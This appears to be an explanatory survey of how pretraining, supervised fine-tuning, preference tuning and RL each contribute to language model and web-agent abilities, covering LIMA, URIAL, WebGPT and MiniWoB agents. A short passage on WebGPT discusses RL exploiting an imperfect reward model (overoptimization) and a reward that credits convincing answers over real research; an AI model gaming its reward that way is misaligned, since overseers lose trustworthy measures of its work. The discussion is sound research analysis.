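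Ettinger and colleagues also tried training the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without DPO. The average score over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RL added and 74.1 with both. RL therefore added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 with it. The gains from the two stages nearly add up here, so counting DPO or RL first makes little difference to the gain credited to each, although each figure comes from a single run.

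MMLU scores changed little at any stage, just as GPT-4's exam average had changed little after RLHF. But RL more than doubled the chat model's score on AIME, which is also an exam. OpenAI's statement that exam ability comes mainly from pretraining was about RLHF in 2023 and doesn't apply to later RL on problems with checkable answers. It probably still holds for exams that mostly test knowledge.

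RL also takes a larger share of compute than it did for InstructGPT. After first releasing the reasoning model, the researchers continued its RL for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which raised its AIME score from 72.5% to 78.1%. That extension alone used about 11% as much GPU time as all of the base model's training, and the scores were still rising when it ended.

The base model and SFT scores can't be compared in the same way, because the researchers tested base models with a different set of tests. The base model had also already seen some of what fine-tuning usually teaches. The researchers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in its mid-training data, and its average on three mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7 during that phase. Attributing all of the base model's mathematical ability to ordinary web text would therefore overstate the contribution of pretraining.

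## How little tuning turns a base model into an assistant

InstructGPT's contractors wrote or ranked responses to tens of thousands of prompts. A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *LIMA* whether an assistant needs nearly that much data. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means turning a base model into an assistant, not the wider problem of giving AI the right goals. A base model has trained on forum arguments, contracts and jokes as well as helpful answers, and on this view fine-tuning mainly teaches it which of these to imitate.

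The idea still has strong defenders. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes all post-training, including RL, as "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides". That is hard to test directly, but Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if fine-tuning mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough, which is easier to test.

### A thousand examples

LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in total, with no reward model and no RL. Stack Exchange and wikiHow supplied 600 of the examples, a Reddit forum for short fiction 150, and an existing collection of language tasks 50. The researchers wrote the other 200. They made the prompts as varied as possible but kept the responses in one style. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models.

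| Compared with | LIMA's response preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

The first of these is the RLHF model that Christiano and Habryka argued about. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size that the researchers tuned on 52,000 examples. In a test with a smaller LLaMA, using up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve the score, but filtering the examples for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale.

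The percentages in the table count ties in LIMA's favour, so raters strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA and text-davinci-003 also had different pretraining, and nobody trained the same LLaMA with RLHF for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that 1,000 examples can produce a competitive chatbot, but it doesn't rule out that RLHF would have improved it. It is even weaker evidence about mathematics or code, because people judged the answers by preference and most of the prompts were open-ended.

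Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak response. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

### No tuning at all

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. The chat version of Llama 2 7B answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which give an answer its structure, politeness or caution.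 Words that carried the facts were mostly the base model's first choice.

This is good evidence that the base model already had the facts, but it understates how differently the two models would answer on their own, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written. If their first choices differ at 22.3% of positions, spread evenly, the base model would diverge from the chat model's answer after four or five tokens. In practice it would usually diverge sooner, because the differences are largest at the start of a response. The count also weights every token equally, so a polite opening matters as much as a wrong digit in a sum.

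Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a list of instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's question. The examples imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. OpenAI's models scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

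| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models did better with URIAL than their tuned versions. But *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results for URIAL on MT-Bench, an established test that asks a question and then a follow-up. On the first question, GPT-4's base model with URIAL scored 7.96 out of 10, compared with 8.96 for the tuned GPT-4. Most of the other models tested also did worse with URIAL than with tuning.

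They also found that much of URIAL's success came from how it chose tokens. When a Mistral base model always picked the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The three examples therefore helped less than they had seemed to, but the result still supports the hypothesis, because the base model could already answer a single question reasonably well without them.

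### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that these experiments mostly tested chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of tasks with checkable results, including grade-school mathematics and coding. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

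$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

with a different constant $b$ for each model and task. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor, which would be 1.58 if $b$ were 5. The pattern has to end before accuracy reaches 100%, but over the range they tested, more examples kept helping.

They also tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of the target task. They measured accuracy and used GPT-4o to pick the better response.

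| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Prefers LIMA-tuned | Prefers task-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong 85% of the time. This weakens the evidence from LIMA and URIAL, which relied on similar judgements, although their open-ended prompts leave less room for a plainly wrong answer. The result shows that the content of the examples matters and that learning to sound like an assistant does little for arithmetic. It doesn't show that 1,000 examples are too few, since both models were tuned on that many.

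Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type and found that most formatting errors disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. This fits the idea that a model picks up style quickly and reasoning more slowly. It doesn't settle whether the reasoning was new, because a base model that already solved a problem once in ten tries would also improve with practice.

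Their last experiment tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact itself, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other required a further step, such as naming that singer's father. They tested the base model and a version already tuned to answer multi-step questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

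| Model and question | Before | After tuning on the facts | With the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Base, two-step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Tuned for reasoning, direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Tuned for reasoning, two-step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning can evidently add facts, though the direct questions are a weak test because the models had trained on those exact questions. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model tuned for reasoning absorbs new knowledge better, but the two-step results only partly support this. Tuning on the facts raised the base model's score by 25 points and the reasoning-tuned model's by 28. The gains differed clearly only when the fact was in the prompt, at 22 and 44 points. The earlier tuning seems to have improved the model's ability to use a fact in the prompt more than its ability to store one.

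None of this refutes the original claim, which was qualified with "almost entirely". A hundred news stories add very little to what a model learns in pretraining. The mathematics results are more of a problem for the claim, because people want assistants to be capable at mathematics, and 1,000 well-chosen chat examples did not bring out that capability.

### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. At each position, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, then multiplies this by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. They froze all of the base model except this last step and trained a correction to the matrix, $\Delta W$, so that

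$$\text{softmax}\big((W + \Delta W)\,f(x)\big)$$

came as close as possible to the chat model's next-token probabilities. Here $f(x)$ is the frozen part of the base model, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The correction can make the model favour different words, but it can't change how the model processes the text before choosing one. The table gives results for Llama 2.

| Test | Size | Base | New last layer | Fully tuned |
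|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful requests, harmful answers | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new last layer captured all of the gain in safety, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. One problem asked for the total cost of three purchases of pastries. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new last layer, it worked out each purchase correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The fully tuned model followed much the same steps and got $694. Partway through the fully tuned model's answer, the base model would have written an 8 where the tuned model wrote a 6. Lin and colleagues count that as one changed token among many.

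However, the 58% measures more than style. A model's output becomes part of its input, so a correction that makes it write out intermediate steps also helps it reason. A shallow change can also be large. For Llama 2 7B, the matrix has a row of 4,096 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens, or 131 million numbers in total.

### The length of the shortest program

The studies so far measure how superficial tuning is by the number of examples, the number of changed tokens or the depth of the change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these measures with the amount of information needed to adapt the model.

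Their definition begins with a task $T$, which consists of a supply of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$:

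$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of the problems from nothing would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. The next step is to give the program free use of a model's weights, $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program now only has to contain what the model lacks. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, the first quantity is large and the second is small when $\theta$ is a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cutoff for "small" and instead plot the performance they can reach at each program length.

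No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the best. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tuning code, and some contain additional weights. The model compresses any text in the program, so text it predicts well takes up few bits. A better pretrained model therefore makes the program shorter, since it may need fewer examples and can compress each one further.

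The programs were often very short. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on grade-school mathematics, whereas none of the three pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested exceeded 29.6% without adaptation. A 151-kilobyte program raised Olmo 3's score to 78.4%. Much longer programs barely improved on that, which fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that the last gains take many more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no conflict with their version of the hypothesis, because it specifies a target score and doesn't require that a few examples be enough to reach the maximum.

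They then compared checkpoints from different points in training. With random weights, the best scores they could get from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 were 1.1% on mathematics and 26.6% on following precise instructions. Gibberish can satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas". With pretrained weights, the best scores were 67.6% and 68.5%, but reaching them took programs of about 0.6 and 3 megabytes, respectively. After post-training, making the programs larger than about 1 kilobyte improved scores little. Post-training also raised the best scores for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instructions.

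On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. Two facts weaken the second claim. Both models' post-training included training data for these two tests, so it is unsurprising that they needed little further help. The pretrained checkpoints also predate mid-training, which greatly improved the Olmo 3 base model's mathematics, so mid-training probably accounts for some of the change credited to post-training.

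Some of the programs are also much longer than necessary. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, so the program presumably contained a complete retrained copy. A program that instead contained the training data and repeated the training could in principle reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

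That possibility points to a larger problem with the definition, which is based on a program's length but not its running time. AlphaZero's code and the rules of chess would fit in a short program, so superhuman chess would count as a simple task even without a pretrained model. The hypothesis in this form could therefore be true even if RL creates most of a model's ability at some task.

### Tone, reasoning and long tasks

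For tone and format, the hypothesis has held up well. A prompt of about 1,000 tokens or a few hundred examples can make a strong base model answer a single question like an assistant. But a model learns only the manner its examples show. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on the LIMA examples, only 13 of which dealt with harmful or toxic requests, raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 66% to 84%. The URIAL prompt, which includes such a request among its three examples, lowered it to 7%.

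The results with random weights show that pretraining is necessary for reasoning, and a short program can bring out much of what the model learned from it. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that fine-tuning only selects a format, since mathematical accuracy kept improving after the format was right. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning can do more than elicit existing behaviour, because good demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

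The hypothesis has the weakest support for tasks that take many turns. Even in conversation, LIMA failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test chats. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data cut its failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues took such a large gain from so few examples as a sign that the ability came from pretraining, a reasonable inference for short chats.

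Prompting alone was less successful. On MT-Bench's follow-up questions, GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 when prompted with URIAL, compared with 9.03 for the tuned GPT-4. URIAL's examples had only one turn each. Adding a second turn to them raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the official tuned version's 7.73. When Zhao and colleagues used the same examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, the two methods did about equally well on the first question, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the follow-up.

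Acting is harder still. When a user asked LIMA to order a pizza, it gave a placeholder instead of a link, explained how to add toppings and said it couldn't place the order. It had learned how an assistant talks about ordering pizza, which is little use to a web agent. Lin and colleagues themselves wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) claim in *LIMI* that a few examples are enough for agents too. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 78 recordings of GPT-5 working with people on software and research tasks. GLM-4.5's average score on AgencyBench, a test of such work, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Tuning on 10,000 coding examples from another dataset raised it only to 47.8%, and tuning on 7,610 web-agent examples lowered it to 36.7%.

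However, GLM-4.5 was already a post-trained agent, so the experiment is weak evidence of what pretraining alone provides. The 78 recordings average 42,400 tokens each and together contain more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and the agent used the same harness in the tests as in the recordings. The training data may also overlap with the test, because one task and the sample query that Xiao and colleagues print to illustrate their demonstrations both involve building a version of the board game Gomoku in stages. On other tests without that harness, the average score rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

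Other developers have concluded that agents need broader training. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) argues that general base models lack the habits an agent needs, so post-training has to teach the capability and the desired behaviour at once. It proposes adding a stage of pretraining on synthetic agent data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and web search, reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its tools, and that mixing in general instruction data made it a much better agent. A few dozen recordings may be enough to redirect a model that is already an agent, but none of these studies turned a base model into a capable agent with so few.

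## Web agents before and after pretrained language models

Researchers trained neural networks to use websites for several years before language models were good enough to help. These early agents show how well demonstrations and RL can work without pretraining, so comparing them with later agents gives a rough idea of what pretraining contributes. The comparison is rough because the networks, the tasks and the way agents operated the browser also changed over those years.

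### Agents without a language model

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents complete web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Later work mostly used its MiniWoB tasks, which are set on synthetic pages of 160 by 210 pixels. Each task has an instruction, such as ticking certain boxes or forwarding an email, and a program that checks the result. Shi and colleagues trained their agent to imitate about 200 demonstrations per task (behavioral cloning), then trained it with RL. Neither step worked well. Cloning alone solved only 5% more tasks than acting at random, and RL that started from a cloned agent often did no better than RL from scratch.

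The main obstacle was that an untrained agent almost never earns a reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-search form copied from the Alaska Airlines mobile site. The page has over 200 elements, and the form takes at least 11 actions. There are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible sequences of 11 choices among 200 elements. Liu and colleagues put the chance that a random agent earns any reward below $10^{-20}$.

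They used demonstrations to narrow the search instead of copying them. For each action in a demonstration, their program lists descriptions that fit it. If the demonstrator clicked on an email from Bob, the list might include "click an element near the text Bob" and "click any element of this type". A workflow is a sequence of these descriptions, one per step. At step $t$ of demonstration $d$, the exploring agent picks description $z$ with probability

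$$\pi_w(z \mid d, t) \propto e^{\psi_{z,t,d}}$$

and then picks at random among the actions on the current page that fit it. RL adjusts the numbers $\psi$ so that descriptions leading to reward become more likely. If workflows cut the choices from 200 to three at every step, a random agent would complete 11 steps once in 177,147 tries, which is often enough to learn from.

A workflow ignores what is on the page, so it solves most tasks only by luck. The program saves the successful runs and trains a neural network on them, and the network then continues training with RL on its own attempts. The table compares this method's success rates, in percent, with those of the same network trained by cloning and then RL. Both methods had ten demonstrations per task.

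| Task | Longest solution (steps) | Cloning, then RL | Workflows alone | Workflows, then network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick up to 6 boxes | 7 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Tick 5 to 12 boxes | 13 | 0 | 43 | 84 |
| Handle an email | 4 | 43 | 3 | 99 |
| Act on one social media post | 2 | 15 | 2 | 100 |
| Act on all matching posts | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Exploration that succeeded 2 or 3% of the time was enough for the network to reach 99 or 100% success on two of the tasks. On the last task, exploration with the workflows produced essentially no successes, and the network learned nothing. The cloned agent failed at ticking many boxes partly because it clicked "Submit" too early. Every demonstration included that click, but the boxes to tick varied.

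On several of the hardest tasks, ten demonstrations used this way produced better results than 1,000 used for cloning and RL. But the method depended on a description language that Liu and colleagues designed by hand. Their agent could type only text copied from the instruction, and they tested it on the 40 of 80 public MiniWoB tasks that required no other typed text.

*Learning to navigate the web* trained an agent without demonstrations. The agent practised on smaller, automatically generated instructions and reached 100% success in several difficult environments. An agent can therefore master a narrow web task through RL, without pretraining or human examples, if its designers start it on tasks it can sometimes complete.

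### Millions of demonstrations

In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the 2017 method had simply lacked data. They paid 77 people to record over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks from MiniWoB++, an extended version of the benchmark. This took about 6,300 hours, compared with 17 hours for World of Bits. They trained one network on all the tasks at once, adding the cloning loss and the RL loss with equal weight.

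The network's average score matched that of people. Training with only cloning or only RL gave far lower scores. The table gives mean scores, out of a maximum of 1, on a few tasks.

| Task | People | Cloning only | Cloning and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Use a search engine | 0.97 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
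| Delete a file in a terminal | 0.88 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The flight-booking task shows why both kinds of training were needed. It has over 1.9 billion possible variations, so RL alone was unlikely to succeed by chance, and cloning alone never completed it, even with all the recorded demonstrations. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the combined method did no better than RL alone, but its scores kept rising as demonstrations were added, up to the full set. Humphreys and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition, but these differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

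This is the best case for imitation and RL without pretraining, and the agent was still very limited. Its vocabulary was 370 words. The program assigned any other word to one of 1,000 shared slots, so unrelated words could be indistinguishable to the network. For most text entry, the agent chose from a list of strings that came with the task. Without the list, it learned to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the right box. The tests used the same 104 kinds of task as the training, with new details each time. An agent like this cannot judge whether an unfamiliar web page answers a question.

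### How much pretraining saved

Eight months later, Gur, Nachum and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on 12,000 public MiniWoB demonstrations, without RL (*Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, 2022). The model read the instruction, its own earlier actions and the page's HTML, the code that defines the page's contents, then wrote the next action as text. Their best agent, built on Google's 3-billion-parameter T5, completed 51.8% of attempts across 48 tasks. It scored about 16 percentage points higher than the cloning-only version of Humphreys and colleagues' agent and used 192 times fewer demonstrations.

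Pretraining can't explain all of the factor of 192, because T5 selected an element by its reference number, whereas the DeepMind agent had to move a mouse to it. Gur and colleagues also ran a better test of pretraining, in which they trained the same networks on the same demonstrations, starting from random weights.

| Network | Parameters | Success without pretraining | Success with pretraining |
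|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 800 million | 18.1% | 46.4% |
| LaMDA | 1 billion | 15.6% | 48.8% |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 11.1% | 51.8% |

Pretraining raised the success rate by a factor of 2.6 to 4.7. The largest network did best with pretraining but worst without it, perhaps because it overfitted the small dataset. Networks without pretraining did as well as pretrained ones only on pages where matching words in the instruction to words on the page was enough to complete the task, and they often wrote commands in an invalid format.

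According to Gur and colleagues, T5's pretraining text contained no HTML, so the advantage can't have come from training on HTML. It must have come from something more general, such as an association between "email" and "address" or the ability to copy a pattern exactly. Pretraining also helped when the task was to label parts of real shopping pages. A pretrained T5 trained on 1,000 labelled examples was more accurate than an unpretrained one trained on the whole dataset of over 20,000.

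Pretraining replaced a great many demonstrations here, but the agents that combined imitation with RL still scored higher on MiniWoB. Neither Gur and colleagues' best agent nor the cloning-only agent trained on 2.4 million demonstrations ever managed to book a flight.

Agents could also learn from few demonstrations without pretraining. Liu and colleagues needed at most ten per task, while Gur and colleagues used roughly 190 per website. Both agents had prior knowledge that narrowed their options. Liu and colleagues had to write this knowledge by hand for one kind of page, whereas pretraining supplied knowledge that also worked on real shopping sites and could help with tasks nobody had anticipated.

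### WebGPT's browser and its training data

WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, had a much more open-ended task than any of the MiniWoB agents. Nakano and colleagues wanted it to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5) by searching the live web and writing a paragraph or so with references. One of their example questions is how to train the local crows to bring gifts.

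The browser showed the model only text. At each step the prompt contained the question, the passages quoted so far, the past actions, the visible part of the current page and the number of actions left. The model had no other memory, because each step began with a fresh prompt. It could issue these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | opens the linked page |
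| Find in page | scrolls to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Quote | saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll up, scroll down, top, back | moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | stops browsing, either to write an answer or to skip a question as nonsensical or controversial |

The model took at most 100 actions, then wrote an answer from the question and its saved quotes. The browser hid results from Reddit and Quora, and any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, to keep the model from copying an existing answer. The model could not fill in forms or edit anything.

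Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers for WebGPT, nearly all on ELI5 questions. Humphreys and colleagues' dataset has about 390 times as many demonstrations, but they took only about four times as many hours to collect (roughly 6,300 against 1,550), because a MiniWoB demonstration took about nine seconds and a WebGPT one around 15 minutes. WebGPT's comparisons took around ten minutes each, which adds another 3,600 hours. WebGPT therefore needed nearly as much human work as the MiniWoB agent, but it could research almost any question.

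The researchers used GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained the models to imitate the demonstrations (behavior cloning) and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons, keeping the rest for evaluation. They used the reward model both for RL on the cloned model and for best-of-n sampling, in which each answer came from its own round of browsing.

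In the RL stage, the researchers followed each full episode of browsing and answering with 15 in which the model only wrote an answer, using the references it had just collected. The model therefore practiced browsing in only one of every 16 episodes, but training was about twice as efficient because answering explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did and took far fewer steps.

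### Cloning, RL and best-of-64

The table shows how often raters preferred the first answer to the second, with ties counted as half. All the models have 175 billion parameters.

| Comparison | First answer preferred |
|---|---|
| RL vs cloning | 58% |
| Cloning with best-of-64 vs cloning | 68% |
| Cloning with best-of-64 vs the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Cloning with best-of-64 vs the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |

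Nakano and colleagues' best system used behavior cloning and best-of-64 sampling, without RL. Adding RL to best-of-n sampling brought no significant benefit, and they left it out of their main evaluations. For the comparison with Reddit answers, they removed the references from the model's answers and hired new raters with minimal instructions, since Reddit answers rarely cite sources. The comparison with the human demonstrators is more informative, because the model and the demonstrators had the same browser and the same goals.

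The Bradley-Terry model puts all the systems on one scale by converting a preference rate $p$ into a score difference of $\ln[p/(1-p)]$. On this scale, best-of-64 is 0.75 points above cloning and 0.24 above the demonstrators. Cloning alone would then be 0.51 below the demonstrators, and raters would prefer its answers 37% of the time. RL adds 0.32 points to cloning, which would raise that rate to 45%. Nakano and colleagues did not report how cloning or RL alone compared with the demonstrators, and preferences may not add up this neatly. If the estimate is roughly right, the cloned model fell somewhat short of the people it imitated, RL closed over half of the gap, and only selection among many attempts took the system past them.

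The advantage of RL over cloning also depended on how carefully the researchers had tuned the cloned model. Tuning the number of training passes and the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) closed much of the original gap. If the cloned model is carelessly tuned, researchers can easily credit RL with a gain that cloning could have delivered.

Cloning human demonstrations was enough to teach the model to use the browser. OpenAI credits the demonstrations with this ability and human feedback with making the answers more helpful and accurate. A test on trivia questions supports the claim about demonstrations. GPT-3, fine-tuned on 256 trivia questions, answered 58.7% of the test correctly from memory and 69.5% when it could read the output of the cloned WebGPT model. Only 143 of the browsing demonstrations had used trivia from the same source, so the searching skill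 carried over to a different kind of question.

### Why RL added so little

Both methods optimised the same reward model, so the difference lies in how they did it. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that having many attempts may help in itself, especially on the web, where the quality of a page can't be predicted before visiting it. With 64 attempts the model visits many more sites, and the reward model scores the results afterwards. An RL-trained model that answers once has to rely on its first search.

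The reward model may also have been easier for RL to exploit. Most of its training answers came from cloned models and best-of-n sampling, so relatively few resembled the unusual answers that RL can produce. The researchers stopped RL for the largest model when it was about 12 nats from the cloned model, nearly four times the 3.2 nats of best-of-64, but RL gained less than half as much as best-of-64 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

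Gao and two WebGPT researchers, Schulman and Hilton, later studied this problem in a controlled setting in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human raters and trained a second, imperfect one on its judgements. They then optimised against the second and measured how the score from the first changed. They report in their summary that RL uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. One plausible reason is that best-of-n changes the model's output only by favouring higher scores, whereas RL updates also cause drift unrelated to the reward. They also warn there that KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare how hard different methods optimise, so the 12 nats don't prove that WebGPT's RL had gone too far.

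Neither explanation fully accounts for why RL did not help on top of best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues point to a loss of variety. RL makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves best-of-64 less to choose from. If 64 varied attempts were already likely to include the answer the reward model scores highest, making that answer more common would help little.

Unlike an agent that places orders, WebGPT could only search and read, so it could discard 63 attempts without doing any harm. Nakano and colleagues found RL somewhat useful when there was too little computing power to sample many answers.

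### What model size says about pretraining

Larger GPT-3 models predict text better after pretraining, so comparing model sizes gives some idea of the benefit of better pretraining. Nakano and colleagues scored the cloned models with a separate reward model. Doubling the number of parameters raised the score by roughly 0.09, and doubling the number of demonstrations raised it by about 0.13.

Going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters takes 7.8 doublings. At 0.09 per doubling, the total gain is 0.71, which corresponds to a preference rate of 67%. By this measure, making the model 230 times larger helped about as much as taking the best of 64 answers. The gain from RL, 0.32, matched the gain from making the model 12 times larger or using five to six times as many demonstrations. These comparisons are rough, because the trend with size was noisy and the fitted rates may not hold over such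 a wide range.

All the WebGPT models were pretrained, so the trend shows only the gain from replacing a model that could already read and write with a better one. It doesn't show that pretraining matters less than the MiniWoB results suggested. The only evidence here of what happens without pretraining comes from Gur and colleagues' networks, which started with random weights and failed at much simpler tasks.

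Fine-tuning also affected how much model size helped. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, larger GPT-3 models did not give more answers that were both true and informative, but larger WebGPT models did. Even the smallest WebGPT model beat the largest GPT-3. Some of this difference is due to web access, and the researchers used human raters to score WebGPT but an automated measure to score GPT-3. Still, the larger models seem to have had abilities that appeared on this test only once they could look things up and had learned to give supported answers.

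### Feasible browsing and untested RL

The evidence strongly suggests that pretraining made open-ended browsing feasible. Before pretraining, the best agents had almost no knowledge of language and needed either hand-built constraints or thousands of hours of recordings to fill in toy forms. Writing a search query, judging whether a page is relevant and summarising it all require knowledge of language, which a few thousand demonstrations could not have taught from scratch. No one trained WebGPT without pretraining to confirm this, but Gur and colleagues' results leave little doubt that it would have failed.

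The evidence on RL is much less clear. WebGPT's reward measured how much raters would like an answer, and the raters judged whether its references supported its claims without doing research of their own. An agent would score as well for finding one convincing page as for tracking down an obscure fact. RL was unlikely to produce a better researcher because so little of the training was spent on browsing and the reward seldom required difficult browsing. On MiniWoB, where the reward was success at the task, adding RL raised the flight-booking score from 0 to 0.87.

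None of these projects combined a large pretrained model with RL that rewarded completing difficult web tasks. Gur and colleagues named this combination as a promising next step. OpenAI also returned to it, and when the company released ChatGPT agent in 2025, team member Casey Chu traced the project back to around 2017. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the part of the agent that operates a computer was code-named "World of Bits 2".

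## What each training stage adds to current web agents

By 2025 many teams were training pretrained language models with RL on web tasks, usually after SFT on recorded sessions. Several have published scores for the same agent after each stage.

Wei and colleagues trained WebAgent-R1 on working copies of five websites, with 9,460 demonstrations and 647 practice tasks. Vattikonda and colleagues used MiniWoB++ and WorkArena, a set of 33 office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained screenshot-reading agents on live public websites. The table gives success rates in percent. "Familiar" tasks are of a kind the agent practised, but with new details, and "new" tasks are of a kind it didn't practise.

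| Study | Starting model | Test | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | WebArena-Lite | 8.5 | 20.6 | 44.8 | – |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | WebArena-Lite | 6.1 | 20.0 | 33.9 | just under 6.1 |
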